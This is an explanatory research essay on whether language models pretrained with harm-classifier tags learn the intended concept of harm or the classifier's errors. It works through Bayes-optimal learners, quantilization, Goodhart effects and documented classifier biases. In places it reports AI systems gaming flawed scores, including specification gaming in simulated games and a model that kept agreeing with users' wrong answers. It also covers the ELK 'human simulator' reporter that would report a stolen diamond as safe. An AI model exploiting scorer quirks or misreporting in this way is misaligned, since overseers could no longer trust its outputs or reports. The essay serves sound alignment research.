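# Do language models conditioned on classifier tags learn the concept or the classifier's quirks?

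## How is a language model conditioned on a classifier's tags?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. The first and by far the largest stage of building one is pretraining, in which the network predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text of billions or trillions of tokens. Before pretraining, some developers run the training text through an automatic classifier that scores it for harm. They then add tags to the text, using a special token or short phrase to mark a passage as acceptable or harmful. The model learns the text and tags together. When the developers later want harmless output, they ask the model for text under the acceptable tag or steer it away from text it associates with the harmful one.

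The result is a tag-conditioned model. Its developers want the tag to mean something like "a person would judge this text harmful", which is the intended property, or the concept. But the tag records the output of the labelling classifier, a program that only approximates that judgement. Whether the model learns the concept or the classifier's own rule, including its errors, may depend on how developers add the tags to the text and what they do with them afterwards.

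### Predicting text, and predicting text given a label

Pretraining adjusts the network so as to raise the log-probability of text that people have already written:

log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each term is the model's log-probability for one token given all the tokens before it. The sum weights every token equally, whether it comes from a recipe or a threat. Training therefore teaches the model to predict the next word of a threat just as it does for a recipe, which is why ordinary pretrained models will continue an insult as readily as a weather report.

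Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, use a toy case to show what a label changes. Suppose the training text comes from two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit, and write f for the source. A model without labels has to guess f from the context:

p(next token | context) = Σ p(next token | context, f) × p(f | context), summed over both sources

The second factor is the model's estimate of which source it is continuing, and whoever writes the prompt controls that estimate. A few Reddit-like sentences will make the model write like Reddit. If developers supply f as an input, the second factor is no longer needed, and the model predicts from p(next token | context, f) alone. Harm tags apply the same idea, with "harmful" and "acceptable" in place of the two websites.

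The technique is older than its use for safety. Castillo and colleagues trace it through CTRL, a 2019 model whose control codes came from sources such as a page's subreddit or web address. Those codes recorded where a text came from, whereas a harm tag is a judgement, and pretraining datasets are too large to pay people to label, so a model assigns the tags. Rallio (2023), in *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models*, a note for the open-source AI group LAION, likened such tags to film ratings and fan-fiction content labels, and mentioned that Google had used the method in PaLM 2. LAION's tags also came from a fine-tuned language model, and Rallio asked users to check its labels against texts they knew well.

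### The classifier and its two kinds of error

A harm classifier takes a passage and returns a number. To make one, developers collect passages, get a label for each from people or a larger model, and train a network to reproduce the labels. Detoxify, for example, is a small open-source network trained on online comments labeled for "toxicity", which roughly means rudeness or disrespect that drives people out of a discussion. Developers can also write a rubric and have a large model apply it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini score web pages from 0 (suitable for everyone, including children) to 5 (hate speech, violent threats, instructions for illegal acts), and used those scores as the reference for classifiers cheap enough to run on a whole corpus. Their rubric gives 2 points to mild medical or financial advice without a disclaimer, so the rubric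 itself covers a good deal of text that few people would call harmful.

Developers pick a threshold score at which the classifier flags a passage as harmful. A false positive is a harmless passage that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a harmful passage that it misses. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Maini and colleagues scored each text with two classifiers and kept the higher score, deliberately accepting more false positives to miss less harm. False positives can be common. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining (2026)* includes an audit of 975 documents that a pretraining classifier had rated severe, of which 2.7% were severe and 61% were benign.

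A classifier has a quirk when it departs from the intended property in a regular way. For example, it might flag most passages containing a certain word, whatever the passages mean, in which case the word is a surface cue. A quirk can also be a blind spot, a kind of harmful text that the classifier regularly fails to flag. A single false positive may instead be an accident, and the difference matters because a model can learn a regular pattern of errors but can only memorise an accident.

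Consider an invented sentence from a local newspaper: *Witnesses said the councillor had called the protesters "filthy animals".* Most readers would not judge it harmful, because it only reports an insult. But suppose a classifier that relies on wording flags it as harmful. Each of the designs below handles this mislabelled sentence differently.

### A token before every sentence

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models of 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens. For the toxicity experiments, they took documents from the Pile, a public text collection, split them into sentences and scored each sentence with the Detoxify classifier. They put a "good" token before each sentence whose toxicity was low enough and a "bad" token before the rest. The training objective is the ordinary sum of log-probabilities over the whole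 sequence of tags and sentences, so the model also learns to predict a sentence's tag from the sentences before it.

Their toxicity threshold was 0.00056, or about one chance in 1,800 if read as a probability. Many sentences that Detoxify rates as very unlikely to be toxic therefore get the "bad" token, and "good" is closer to "spotless" than to "probably fine". The councillor's sentence would almost certainly get a "bad" token, while its neighbours in the same article might well get a "good" one.

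They left a random 1% of sentences untagged so that the model could still handle plain text. To generate text, they gave the model a beginning-of-document marker followed by a "good" token, then sampled. If there was a prompt, they put the "good" token before it. In the toxicity experiments, they also set the probability of both tags to zero during sampling. The whole output was therefore conditioned on the one tag at the start, although nearly every sentence in training had its own.

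The same paper applies the method to Python code, using a program that checks each line against the language's official style guide. The checker's verdicts closely match the intended property because the style guide is a written set of rules and the checker mostly implements them. Toxicity has no such rulebook, so the coding results are weak evidence about harm.

### A score or an instruction before a long passage

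In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at NVIDIA (2023) used models of 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They scored text with Perspective, a commercial toxicity service. They split documents into 2,000-token samples and scored each sample, because a whole document's score can be wrong for the part the model trains on.

They used two thresholds. A sample scoring 0.5 or more could receive a toxic tag, one scoring below 0.1 could receive a non-toxic tag, and everything between stayed as it was. The tag took one of two forms:

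- In the version they call MEDA, it is a line of metadata, "toxicity: 0.5" or "toxicity: 0.1". The number looks like a measurement but works as a two-way label, because a sample that scored 0.8 still gets "toxicity: 0.5".
- In the version they call INST, it is a phrase in English, picked at random from a short list. One of the non-toxic phrases is "This is a non-toxic post. Post:" and another asks for the text to continue "in a respectable manner".

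Nine in ten eligible toxic samples got a toxic tag. Among eligible non-toxic samples, nine in ten got a non-toxic tag under INST and half did under MEDA. Only 4.14% of the corpus scored 0.5 or higher, so about 3.7% of all samples had a toxic tag, and between 65% and 79% had no tag. To generate text, the developers put the non-toxic tag before the prompt and let the model continue.

Two features of this design could affect what a model learns. First, the middle band is untagged, so the model sees tags only for the classifier's clearer verdicts. A long report on a council meeting with one quoted insult might score 0.3 and get no tag, though if it reached 0.5, the toxic tag would apply to the whole report, including the budget debate. Second, the INST phrases use real words. A special token has no meaning before training and gets all of it from the classifier's verdicts, whereas "toxic" and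 "respectable" also appear throughout the corpus in sentences written by people. In principle, a model could draw on that ordinary usage to interpret the tag, but whether models do so is an empirical question.

### A warning scattered through flagged text, and SafeBeam

Maini and colleagues tag only the passages that the classifier flags. Before each word after the first, they insert a special token meaning "potentially unsafe content" with a probability of 5%. They also tried rates of 3% and 10%. In a flagged report on the councillor, the token would be as likely to appear before "Witnesses" in a later sentence as before "filthy", so it indicates only that the passage was flagged.

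The same 1.7-billion-parameter models also trained on refusals, moral lessons and rewritten versions of harmful pages, which makes it harder to attribute any behaviour to the tag alone. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reuses the method and describes the tag as ordinary text that the model predicts, with no change to the training objective.

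Before any tag has appeared in a text, an ideal predictor would give a tag at the next position a probability of roughly 0.05 × p(the classifier flagged this passage | the text so far). This probability never exceeds about 0.05, but it rises and falls with the evidence, so it gives the model a running estimate of whether the passage was flagged.

SafeBeam, the search procedure that Maini and colleagues built on top, reads this alarm while the model writes. It modifies beam search, a standard way of generating text in which the program keeps several partial texts ("beams") alive and extends them in parallel. At each step SafeBeam does the following:

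1. It takes each beam and lists the N most probable next tokens, which gives a pool of slightly longer candidate texts.
2. For each candidate it adds up the log-probability of the whole text so far.
3. It looks one token ahead and reads off the probability that the warning token would come next.
4. It discards the half of the pool for which that probability is highest.
5. From the remaining half it keeps the k candidates with the highest log-probability, and these become the new beams.

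With two beams and three possible continuations each, for example, SafeBeam has six candidates. It discards the three with the highest warning scores, then keeps the two most probable of the remaining three. Because it compares candidates only with each other, it discards half of them even when all are harmless, and keeps the lower-scoring half for the next step even when all are harmful. When the text is long enough, SafeBeam returns the most probable surviving beam. If the model writes the warning token itself, Sam and colleagues count the response as short-circuited, and they note that a deployed system could substitute a stock refusal.

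In the Korbak and Prabhumoye designs, the model receives the tag as input and writes text to match it. SafeBeam uses the tag as an output and never puts it in the prompt, so the method depends on how well the model predicts the tag the classifier would assign to the text the model is writing.

All of these designs place the tag in the same stream of tokens as the text. Castillo and colleagues have since moved it into a separate component that the main network can read and the text can't alter. They also replaced the single label with 844, each standing for a group of features found inside another language model. These labels still come from a model that classifies the text, so each one could separately differ from the property it is meant to mark.

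### Filtering and optimisation are different things

Filtering uses the same classifier but removes the flagged text. For comparison, Korbak and colleagues averaged the scores within each document and dropped documents whose average fell below a cut-off. Prabhumoye and colleagues removed every sample scoring 0.5 or above and topped up the corpus with non-toxic ones. Filtering is still used, and the *Beam Model Technical Report (2026)* lists automated filtering for sexual content and personal data among its safety measures. As with tags, what a filter flags differs from what it is meant to catch. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering (2026)*, which removes individual tokens rather than whole documents, acknowledges that the ideal filter would remove tokens that improve dangerous capabilities, while the actual classifier removes tokens that are topically related to those capabilities.

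If a classifier wrongly flags reports of insults as harmful, a model trained on filtered data gets fewer of those reports, while a tag-conditioned model is trained on all of them, each tagged as harmful. Tagging therefore gives the model more information about the classifier than filtering does, which makes it more pressing to ask whether the model learns the concept or the classifier's quirks.

Tagged pretraining also differs from optimising a model against a score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to adjust a model after pretraining, the model writes answers, a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the scorer overrates some kind of answer, training tends to push the model towards it, including answers that no person would have written. In tagged pretraining, the classifier runs once over existing text and never scores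 the model's own writing. The classifier's mistakes on that text can cause errors in the model, but training doesn't reward the model for writing text that the classifier would misjudge in new ways.

The distinction between training on tags and optimizing against a classifier isn't perfectly clean. Korbak and colleagues also tested reward-weighted regression, which gives higher-scoring sentences more weight in training and falls somewhere between tagging and reinforcement learning. They also chose their threshold partly by scoring samples from trained models with the same classifier that supplied the tags. SafeBeam is a mild form of search that picks the text to which the model assigns the lowest probability of a harmfulness tag. This favours harmless text, but also harmful text that the model fails to recognize.

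### The question, stated exactly

Let h(x) be 1 when a person would judge text x harmful and 0 otherwise, and let c(x) be the label the classifier gives the same text. (People disagree about harm, so h is an idealisation, but they agree well enough on many texts.) The developers want the tags to match h, but every tag in the training data comes from c. The disagreement set is the set of texts for which h(x) ≠ c(x). It includes the councillor's sentence. It also includes a courteous paragraph explaining why landlords should turn away members of some ethnic group, if the classifier passes it because it contains no rude words.

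A model that has learned h and a model that has learned c behave differently only on the disagreement set. Under the acceptable tag, a model that follows c will avoid reporting the councillor's insult and will write the courteous paragraph about as often as such paragraphs occur in text the classifier passed. A model that follows h will report the insult and leave the paragraph out. The same test applies to SafeBeam's alarm, which should rise on the news report if the model follows c and on the courteous paragraph if it follows h. A classifier's score for the output can't show which function the model follows, because the scorer is c itself or something like it. *A Coin Flip Per Token (2026)*, a paper on steering models during use, presents its own toxicity scores as a metric for comparison and "not as ground truth". A model could also follow c on some quirks and h on others.

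## What would a perfect learner of the tags have learned?

A learner with unlimited data and capacity would learn c, the classifier's rule, including all its errors. This follows from the training objective and one line of probability, neither of which involves h, the judgement the developers care about.

### The optimum contains only the classifier

Training raises the average log-probability that the model gives to the passages following each tag. That average is highest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies of those passages, and Bayes' rule gives the frequencies:

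p(x | good) = p(x) × P(good | x) / P(good)

Here p(x) is how often text x occurs in the corpus, and P(good) is the share of the corpus with the acceptable tag. Because the classifier applies a fixed threshold, P(good | x) is 1 for any text it passes and 0 for any text it flags. So:

p(x | good) = p(x) / P(good) if the classifier passes x, and 0 otherwise

Under the acceptable tag, a perfect learner writes ordinary internet text without the flagged passages, and the probabilities of all other text are scaled up to add to 1. The same formula holds for a sentence in the middle of a document if every term is also conditioned on the preceding text. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), describes tagged training as a combination of the distribution of internet text and the scorer that annotated it.

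The details of the tagging scheme matter less than one might expect. Prabhumoye and colleagues left a random tenth of their eligible toxic samples untagged, but this multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 0.9, so the fraction doesn't change. It depends on which texts were eligible, and they determined that by the classifier's score.

The formula can also be written one word at a time, which shows what a perfect learner has to compute:

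p(next word | text so far, good) = p(next word | text so far) × P(good | text so far and next word) / P(good | text so far)

*TRACE Back from the Future* (2025), a paper on steering text with a classifier, calls the probability in the numerator the expected attribute probability. It is generally intractable to compute exactly, because it averages over every way the text could continue. In the councillor example, suppose that 70% of sentences beginning "Witnesses said the councillor had called the protesters" pass the classifier, but only 10% of those that continue with "filthy" do. Conditioning on the acceptable tag then cuts the probability of "filthy" to a seventh of its usual value. A perfect learner makes this adjustment at every word, so it must keep predicting whether the classifier will pass the finished sentence, not whether a person would find it acceptable.

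### A million sentences

Suppose that 4% of a million sentences are harmful, and that the classifier catches 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Tagged "good" | Tagged "bad" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8,000 | 32,000 | 40,000 |
| Harmless | 940,800 | 19,200 | 960,000 |
| Total | 948,800 | 51,200 | 1,000,000 |

Under the "good" tag, a perfect learner produces harmful sentences at a rate of 8,000 in 948,800, or 0.84%, a large improvement on 4%. But if the developers measure the output with the classifier that supplied the tags, they'll find no harm, because the classifier passes every kind of harm that remains.

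Harmless sentences make up 37.5% of the "bad" stream, and the learner never writes any of those 19,200 sentences under the "good" tag. The audit of severe-rated documents described earlier found an even higher share of harmless text.

The disagreement set is the 8,000 missed sentences plus the 19,200 wrongly flagged ones. It makes up only 2.7% of the corpus but accounts for more than half of what a model can learn from the tags.

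### What the tag is worth, in bits

A bit is the amount of information in one fair coin flip. If a tag makes a sentence twice as probable, it has saved the model one bit on that sentence. Since the classifier's verdict depends only on the sentence, the average saving available from the tag equals the tag's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable it is:

H(c) = −0.0512 log₂ 0.0512 − 0.9488 log₂ 0.9488 ≈ 0.29 bits per sentence

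Now consider a learner that understands harm perfectly and knows how often the classifier errs, but knows nothing about which sentences it gets wrong. For this learner, "good" means a 0.84% chance of a harmful sentence of any kind. The uncertainty it can't remove is the entropy of the tag when h is already known:

H(c | h) = 0.04 × 0.722 + 0.96 × 0.141 ≈ 0.16 bits per sentence

The numbers 0.722 and 0.141 are the entropies of an 80/20 split and a 2/98 split. So the intended property explains about 0.13 of the 0.29 bits, and the remaining 0.16 come from knowing the classifier's errors. This concept learner would still write harmful text 0.84% of the time, the rate in the "good" stream. Its harmful text would be an ordinary mixture that includes threats and slurs, while the perfect learner's would consist entirely of the kinds the classifier misses.

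A model that took "good" to mean strictly harmless would do far worse in training. It would give zero probability to the 8,000 harmful sentences tagged "good", and the penalty for giving zero probability to something that occurs is infinite. The training objective therefore penalizes the interpretation of the tag that developers would most like the model to have.

The incentive to learn the quirks is small for each sentence, but it recurs throughout training. If a small model needs about 4 bits per token, a 20-token sentence takes 80 bits, and the 0.16-bit reward is 0.2% of that. A corpus of 3.32 billion tokens, the size Korbak and colleagues used, would hold about 166 million such sentences.

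The reward for learning a quirk is also concentrated in a few sentences. Suppose the classifier always flags harmless sentences that contain a particular identity term, and one sentence in 10,000 is like this. The concept learner assigns them the 2% flag rate of harmless sentences in general, so it underestimates how often they appear under the "bad" tag by a factor of 50. Learning the quirk saves log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, each time one appears, but less than a thousandth of a bit per sentence averaged over the corpus. The corpus of 166 million sentences would still contain about 16,600 of them, which is plenty to learn from.

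Real documents weaken the tag's influence because the preceding text often reveals the verdict. In a thread full of abuse, a "bad" tag on the next post adds little information. In general, according to Castillo and colleagues, the lowest loss a model can reach falls from H(Y | C), the entropy of the next segment Y given its context C, to H(Y | C, F) when the model also sees labels F. The size of this drop is the model's incentive to use the labels. To increase it, they splice their training documents so that earlier text predicts what follows less well. The drop doesn't distinguish the part of a label that matches its intended meaning from the part that doesn't, so a stronger incentive to use the labels can also be a stronger incentive to learn their errors.

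### How much conditioning can amplify a blind spot

A worse outcome than copying the classifier's mistakes would be to exaggerate them, and here there is a reassuring bound. Let A be any kind of text, such as courteous paragraphs like the earlier one about landlords. Then:

P(A | good) = P(A and good) / P(good) ≤ P(A) / P(good)

The inequality holds because texts that are of kind A and also pass the classifier can't outnumber texts of kind A. In the worked example P(good) is 0.9488, so conditioning on "good" can multiply the frequency of any kind of text by at most 1/0.9488, or about 1.05. A kind of text reaches this limit only if the classifier passes every instance of it. Harmful text in the classifier's blind spot therefore stays close to its natural rate. If the landlord paragraphs made up 100 in every million passages of the corpus, they would make up about 105 in every million under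 the tag.

The figure of 1.05 applies to a single passage drawn without a prompt. With a prompt, the limit becomes 1 / P(good | prompt), which can be much larger. Suppose a user pastes in a racist thread and the classifier would flag 95% of the likely continuations. The bound is then 20, and politely worded racism, which passes, could become up to 20 times more common than it would be without the tag. Length loosens the bound too. If the model wrote 100 sentences under the tag and the classifier's verdicts on them were independent, the limit for the whole document would be 1.05 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 190 before rounding the 1.05. (Verdicts within a document tend to agree, so the real limit would be lower.)

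The bound does not apply to SafeBeam, the search procedure described earlier. The proof assumes that the model draws text at random from p(x | good), but SafeBeam returns the one candidate left after its search, however rare that text was.

### Optimisation has no such limit

Reinforcement learning against a score usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), by Korbak, Perez and Buckley, shows that the best possible result of this training is the original distribution multiplied by a function of the reward r(x):

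p*(x) = p(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof that p* maximizes the training objective. The objective equals a constant minus β times the divergence from p*, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, only when the two distributions are identical.

Conditioning is the special case where r(x) is the log-probability that the classifier would call x inoffensive and β is 1, which turns the formula back into Bayes' rule. With this r(x), the formula weights each text by its probability of passing raised to the power 1/β, so lowering β turns small differences in score into large differences in frequency. If two texts have passing probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999, the higher score increases the second text's relative frequency by less than 1% at β = 1, by a factor of about 2.5 at β = 0.01, and by a factor of about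 8,500 at β = 0.001. If the higher score comes from a quirk of the classifier, optimisation at low β makes texts with that quirk much more common.

A two-way tag prevents this, at least in the ideal case. All text that passes the threshold gets the same tag, however clean it scores, so an optimiser has no finer differences to exploit.

These results describe optima, and actual reinforcement learning often stops well short of them. Korbak separates the mathematical result from the claim that models trained this way behave like conditional models in practice. The penalty also doesn't fix a faulty scorer. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites evidence that, for a given amount of change, training with an explicit KL penalty gains more measured reward but no more true reward. Korbak's case for conditioning is that developers will never be certain they have the right reward function, and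 that staying close to human text keeps a model away from strange behaviour that happens to score well.

### What happens at extreme scores

The bound gets looser as the tag covers a smaller share of text. If developers used a separate tag for the cleanest 1% of text, the bound would rise from 1.05 to 100. Suppose landlord paragraphs are one text in 10,000 and happen to get the lowest harm scores of all. They would make up one in 100 of the texts the model writes under that tag, and all of them under a tag for the cleanest 0.01%.

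Jessica Taylor analysed this trade-off in 2015 for AI agents choosing actions. A quantilizer ranks possible actions by estimated value and picks at random from the top fraction q of some trusted distribution, such as the things a person might do. Taylor worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose announcement *New paper* (2015) gives the guarantee that picking from the top 10% causes, in expectation, at most 10 times as much harm as picking from the whole trusted distribution, and picking from the top 1% at most 100 times as much. A tag-conditioned model whose tag marks the cleanest 95% of text is a very cautious quantilizer, with q = 0.95. MIRI also notes that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games, which fits with the bound loosening over a long document.

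*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves the inequality above, with q in place of P(good), and tests quantilization on three simulated games whose scoring was deliberately wrong. In one, a hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward when the real aim was to stay up and travel. A standard optimiser learned to lean forward and fall over. In all three games, the optimisers scored well on the faulty measure but badly on the true one, where the quantilizers beat them. Compared with plain imitation of the human players, which involves no selection, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two games.

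Whether extreme selection still brings any benefit depends on how often the scorer makes enormous mistakes. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the score U as the sum of true quality V and an error X, and ask what happens to average quality as developers keep only text above a higher and higher threshold. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They prove two results for errors that are independent of quality:

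- If the error is sufficiently heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve, and quality has thinner tails, average quality falls back to that of unselected text. An enormous score then nearly always comes from an enormous error.
- If the tails of the error are thin enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit.

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues used open-source reward models to score 30,000 strings of random tokens and 16,000 samples of model-written text. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. The team also searched directly for strings with very high rewards, but found only small gains, from strings that the language model would almost never write.

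The independence assumption is harder to accept for harm classifiers, because quirks are regular errors, which by definition depend on the text. Kwa and colleagues recognise this problem and construct an example where errors average zero at every level of quality but are large only for text of middling quality. Keeping the highest-scoring text then selects middling text, however high the threshold. They suspect that this kind of dependence explains why earlier experiments found that true quality fell under heavy optimisation even though rewards appear light-tailed.

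For the tags developers have used so far, most of this is a warning about what to avoid. A harm probability can't exceed 1, and Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded score rules out the catastrophic case. A threshold that passes most text is also far from the extremes. The danger grows if developers add finer grades of "good" and ask for the top one.

### The same choice in *Eliciting latent knowledge*

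The choice between c and h resembles a problem that *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes for far more capable systems. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. Another part, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter by watching the video and supplying answers.

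This training could produce either of two reporters. A *direct translator* reports what the predictor has computed about the diamond. A *human simulator* reports what a person watching the video would conclude. They give the same answer whenever the person is right. If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

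Here, the classifier has the role of the human labeller. A tag-conditioned model could connect the tag to what it has learned about harm from its training text, or it could simulate the classifier.

Christiano and colleagues worry mostly about the case where the labels are perfect. If the people labelling the training data never make a mistake, both reporters have the same loss, and it isn't obvious which one training would find. A single mistake gives the human simulator the lower loss, because it copies the mistake. They set data errors aside, partly because they see many promising ways to reduce them, and partly because a training method that favoured the honest reporter should tolerate a few. They suggest roughly that if 10,000 examples were enough to learn the honest reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be fine.

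In the worked example the error rate is 2.7%, or 272 in 10,000. By this standard, tagged pretraining is in a worse position than the diamond vault, because the training data already contains many misleading examples. It is in a better position in another respect, because people can find and inspect the disagreement set. Any competent reader can see that the councillor's sentence is a news report, whereas nobody can label the cases that matter most in the vault, since the thief's trick is beyond human understanding.

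The reporter could be a mix of the two. After publishing the report, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions. One family of proposals would compress the predictor's internal state so that it could still answer questions but would no longer show what a person would believe. *ELK prize results* says the organisers expected the best compression to rely on something like direct translation in some places and something more like imitation of humans in others. A language model could likewise follow the classifier on slurs, where the rule is simple and examples are plentiful, and use a broader concept of harm elsewhere.

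### Why real models may land somewhere else

The optimum describes a learner that has seen every text as often as it occurs, whereas a real corpus is a sample. A quirk that affects one sentence in 10,000 will show up thousands of times, but one that affects a particular phrase in a particular dialect might show up twice, which is hardly enough to tell a rule from an accident. The calculation also determines the model's behaviour only for text that occurs in the corpus. Two rules that agree on all the training data have the same loss, however much they differ on a new kind of prompt.

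The language model's capacity is also limited. The version of Detoxify that Korbak and colleagues used is built on a network of 124 million parameters, the same size as the language models they trained on its outputs. To reproduce the classifier fully, the language model would have to fit something as large as itself alongside everything else it was learning. Learning what counts as an insult in general might be a better use of capacity, because it also helps to predict how people reply to insults. But a list of swear words takes less capacity than either, and it captures a good part of any toxicity classifier's behaviour. Limited capacity therefore favours simple rules, and the simplest could be the concept, a surface cue, or a blend of the two.

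*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra et al., 2026) makes a similar argument about training on flawed feedback. Neural networks tend to fit simple functions first, so a model that already has a clear concept of the intended behaviour may not learn scattered errors. It is more likely to learn systematic errors, because a simple but wrong rule can account for many of them.

One of their experiments shows that the training objective alone may do little to determine what a model learns. They used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model to judge whether a user's answer to an addition problem was right, with a reward that partly favoured agreeing with the user. Each prompt included a label giving the strength of that bias. At test time they set the label to zero, a value absent from training, to see whether the model would stop agreeing with wrong answers. They trained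 the model nine times, changing only the random seed. In six runs it learned to follow the label, and in the other three it kept agreeing with users who were wrong.

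## What do harm classifiers get wrong?

Most of what researchers know about the quirks of harm classifiers comes from studying Perspective, the toxicity scorer that Prabhumoye and colleagues used for their tags. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered it free since 2017. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study it, including 29 that used it to filter pretraining data.

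Some of a harm classifier's errors come from how its training data was labelled. Jigsaw's public definition counts a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the scheme for labelling the training data required only one of the two. A rude remark that would drive nobody away could therefore count as toxic, and even a classifier that reproduced every label would depart from the definition. Detoxify, which Korbak and colleagues used to produce their tags, was trained on datasets that Jigsaw published, so it learned Jigsaw's idea of toxicity.

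### Harmless text that classifiers flag

Early versions of Jigsaw's toxicity classifier gave high scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017), by Jigsaw's own researchers, traced this to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia editors' discussions of articles. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in the test sample were toxic, which implies that roughly 58% of comments containing the word were toxic. On this data, a classifier that treats the word as a sign of toxicity is right more often than not, but it is wrong when people use the word harmlessly, such as to describe themselves.

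The quirk also varies by term. "Queer" was five times as common in toxic comments as in comments overall, and "homosexual" four times, while "atheist" and "feminist" were about equally common in both. The classifier had learned which groups abusive Wikipedia editors often insulted.

This is hard to detect with ordinary test comments, so Dixon and colleagues generated 77,000 artificial sentences, half toxic and half harmless, by slotting identity terms into templates. They then retrained the classifier with 4,620 extra passages from Wikipedia articles that used the over-represented terms harmlessly. They measured the result by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic text above a random harmless one. On the template sentences, AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.960, whereas adding the same number of random passages lowered it to 0.946. On ordinary comments, it was 0.960 before the fix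 and 0.959 after, so a developer who compared the two classifiers only on ordinary comments would have had no reason to prefer the repaired one.

Dialect has a similar effect. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and an African-American English equivalent, with "his ass" in place of "him", a score of 95%. They also trained classifiers on two widely used collections of labelled tweets. One marked 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African-American English as offensive, against 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. The other wrongly marked 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively, as abusive. Sap and colleagues identified dialect by vocabulary, and some of the marker words are mild swear words, so part of the dialect quirk may be a reaction to swearing.

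Those error rates are accurate only if the human labels are correct, and a separate experiment in the same paper suggests that some may not be. Crowdworkers judged 1,351 tweets. When they saw only the text, they said that a tweet in African-American English could offend someone 42.5% of the time. This fell to 33.1% when they were told the tweet's likely dialect, and to 30.1% when they were asked to consider the author's likely race. Some tweets labelled offensive would therefore look harmless to a better-informed reader, so the 46.3% may be an underestimate.

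Swearing is probably the simplest cue. Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, inserted a common curse word into five friendly or neutral sentences, such as "You are great". Perspective's scores for four of them rose from between 0.02 and 0.06 to between 0.68 and 0.85. Detoxify's documentation, which Hartmann and colleagues quote, warns that the classifier scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author".

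Other false positives come from missing context. Perspective scores a short text without information about who wrote it, to whom, or in reply to what. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which it flagged reclaimed slurs (insults the targeted group has adopted for its own use) and counterspeech (replies that oppose hateful posts). The councillor's sentence from the local newspaper closely resembles counterspeech because it repeats abuse to report it.

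Perspective's scores are also easy to misread as probabilities. Jigsaw normalises them against a dataset that is half toxic, unlike most real corpora. Suppose a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of toxicity in such a dataset, or odds of 9 to 1. In a corpus where only 4% of texts are toxic, the odds would be 9 × 4/96, or 0.375, which is a chance of about 27%. Many of the texts flagged at a threshold that sounds strict could therefore be harmless.

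### Harmful text that classifiers pass

If a classifier relies on offensive vocabulary, it should miss hatred expressed without it. ToxiGen, a dataset published in 2022, consists largely of such text. *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole* (Dutta, Khorramrouz and colleagues, 2024) describes how ToxiGen's makers used a language model against a toxicity classifier to produce toxic statements that the classifier couldn't detect. Because they searched for failures, ToxiGen can show that classifiers miss some harmful text, but it is a poor guide to how much they miss on the web.

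HateCheck, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, covers both kinds of error. It borrows functional testing from software engineering, where each test checks one thing a program should be able to do. Each HateCheck test is a group of short sentences. One group expresses hatred by implication, another uses reclaimed slurs, and another quotes hateful remarks to condemn them. A classifier that depends on vocabulary will tend to miss the implied hatred and wrongly flag the other two groups. HateCheck reports each test separately because an average over all the sentences would hide this difference.

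More recent results are similar. Hartmann and colleagues report that in tests published in 2025, Perspective systematically missed implicit hate speech and under-detected hatred against marginalised groups. Another 2025 study compared Perspective's scores with human judgements of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. The best F1 score at any threshold was 0.33. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that were correctly flagged with the share of target texts caught, and a perfect score is 1. Some of the shortfall arises because Perspective wasn't built to measure exactly incivility. A third 2025 study found that Perspective detected hate speech very poorly in realistic conditions but still did better than academic classifiers. In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) had already reported weaknesses in several categories of toxicity, using a test set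 designed to find them.

These studies suggest that a classifier can flag a group's own conversations, which contain identity terms and reclaimed slurs, while passing politely worded hostile text about the same group. A classifier that scores words and ignores how the writer uses them would make both errors.

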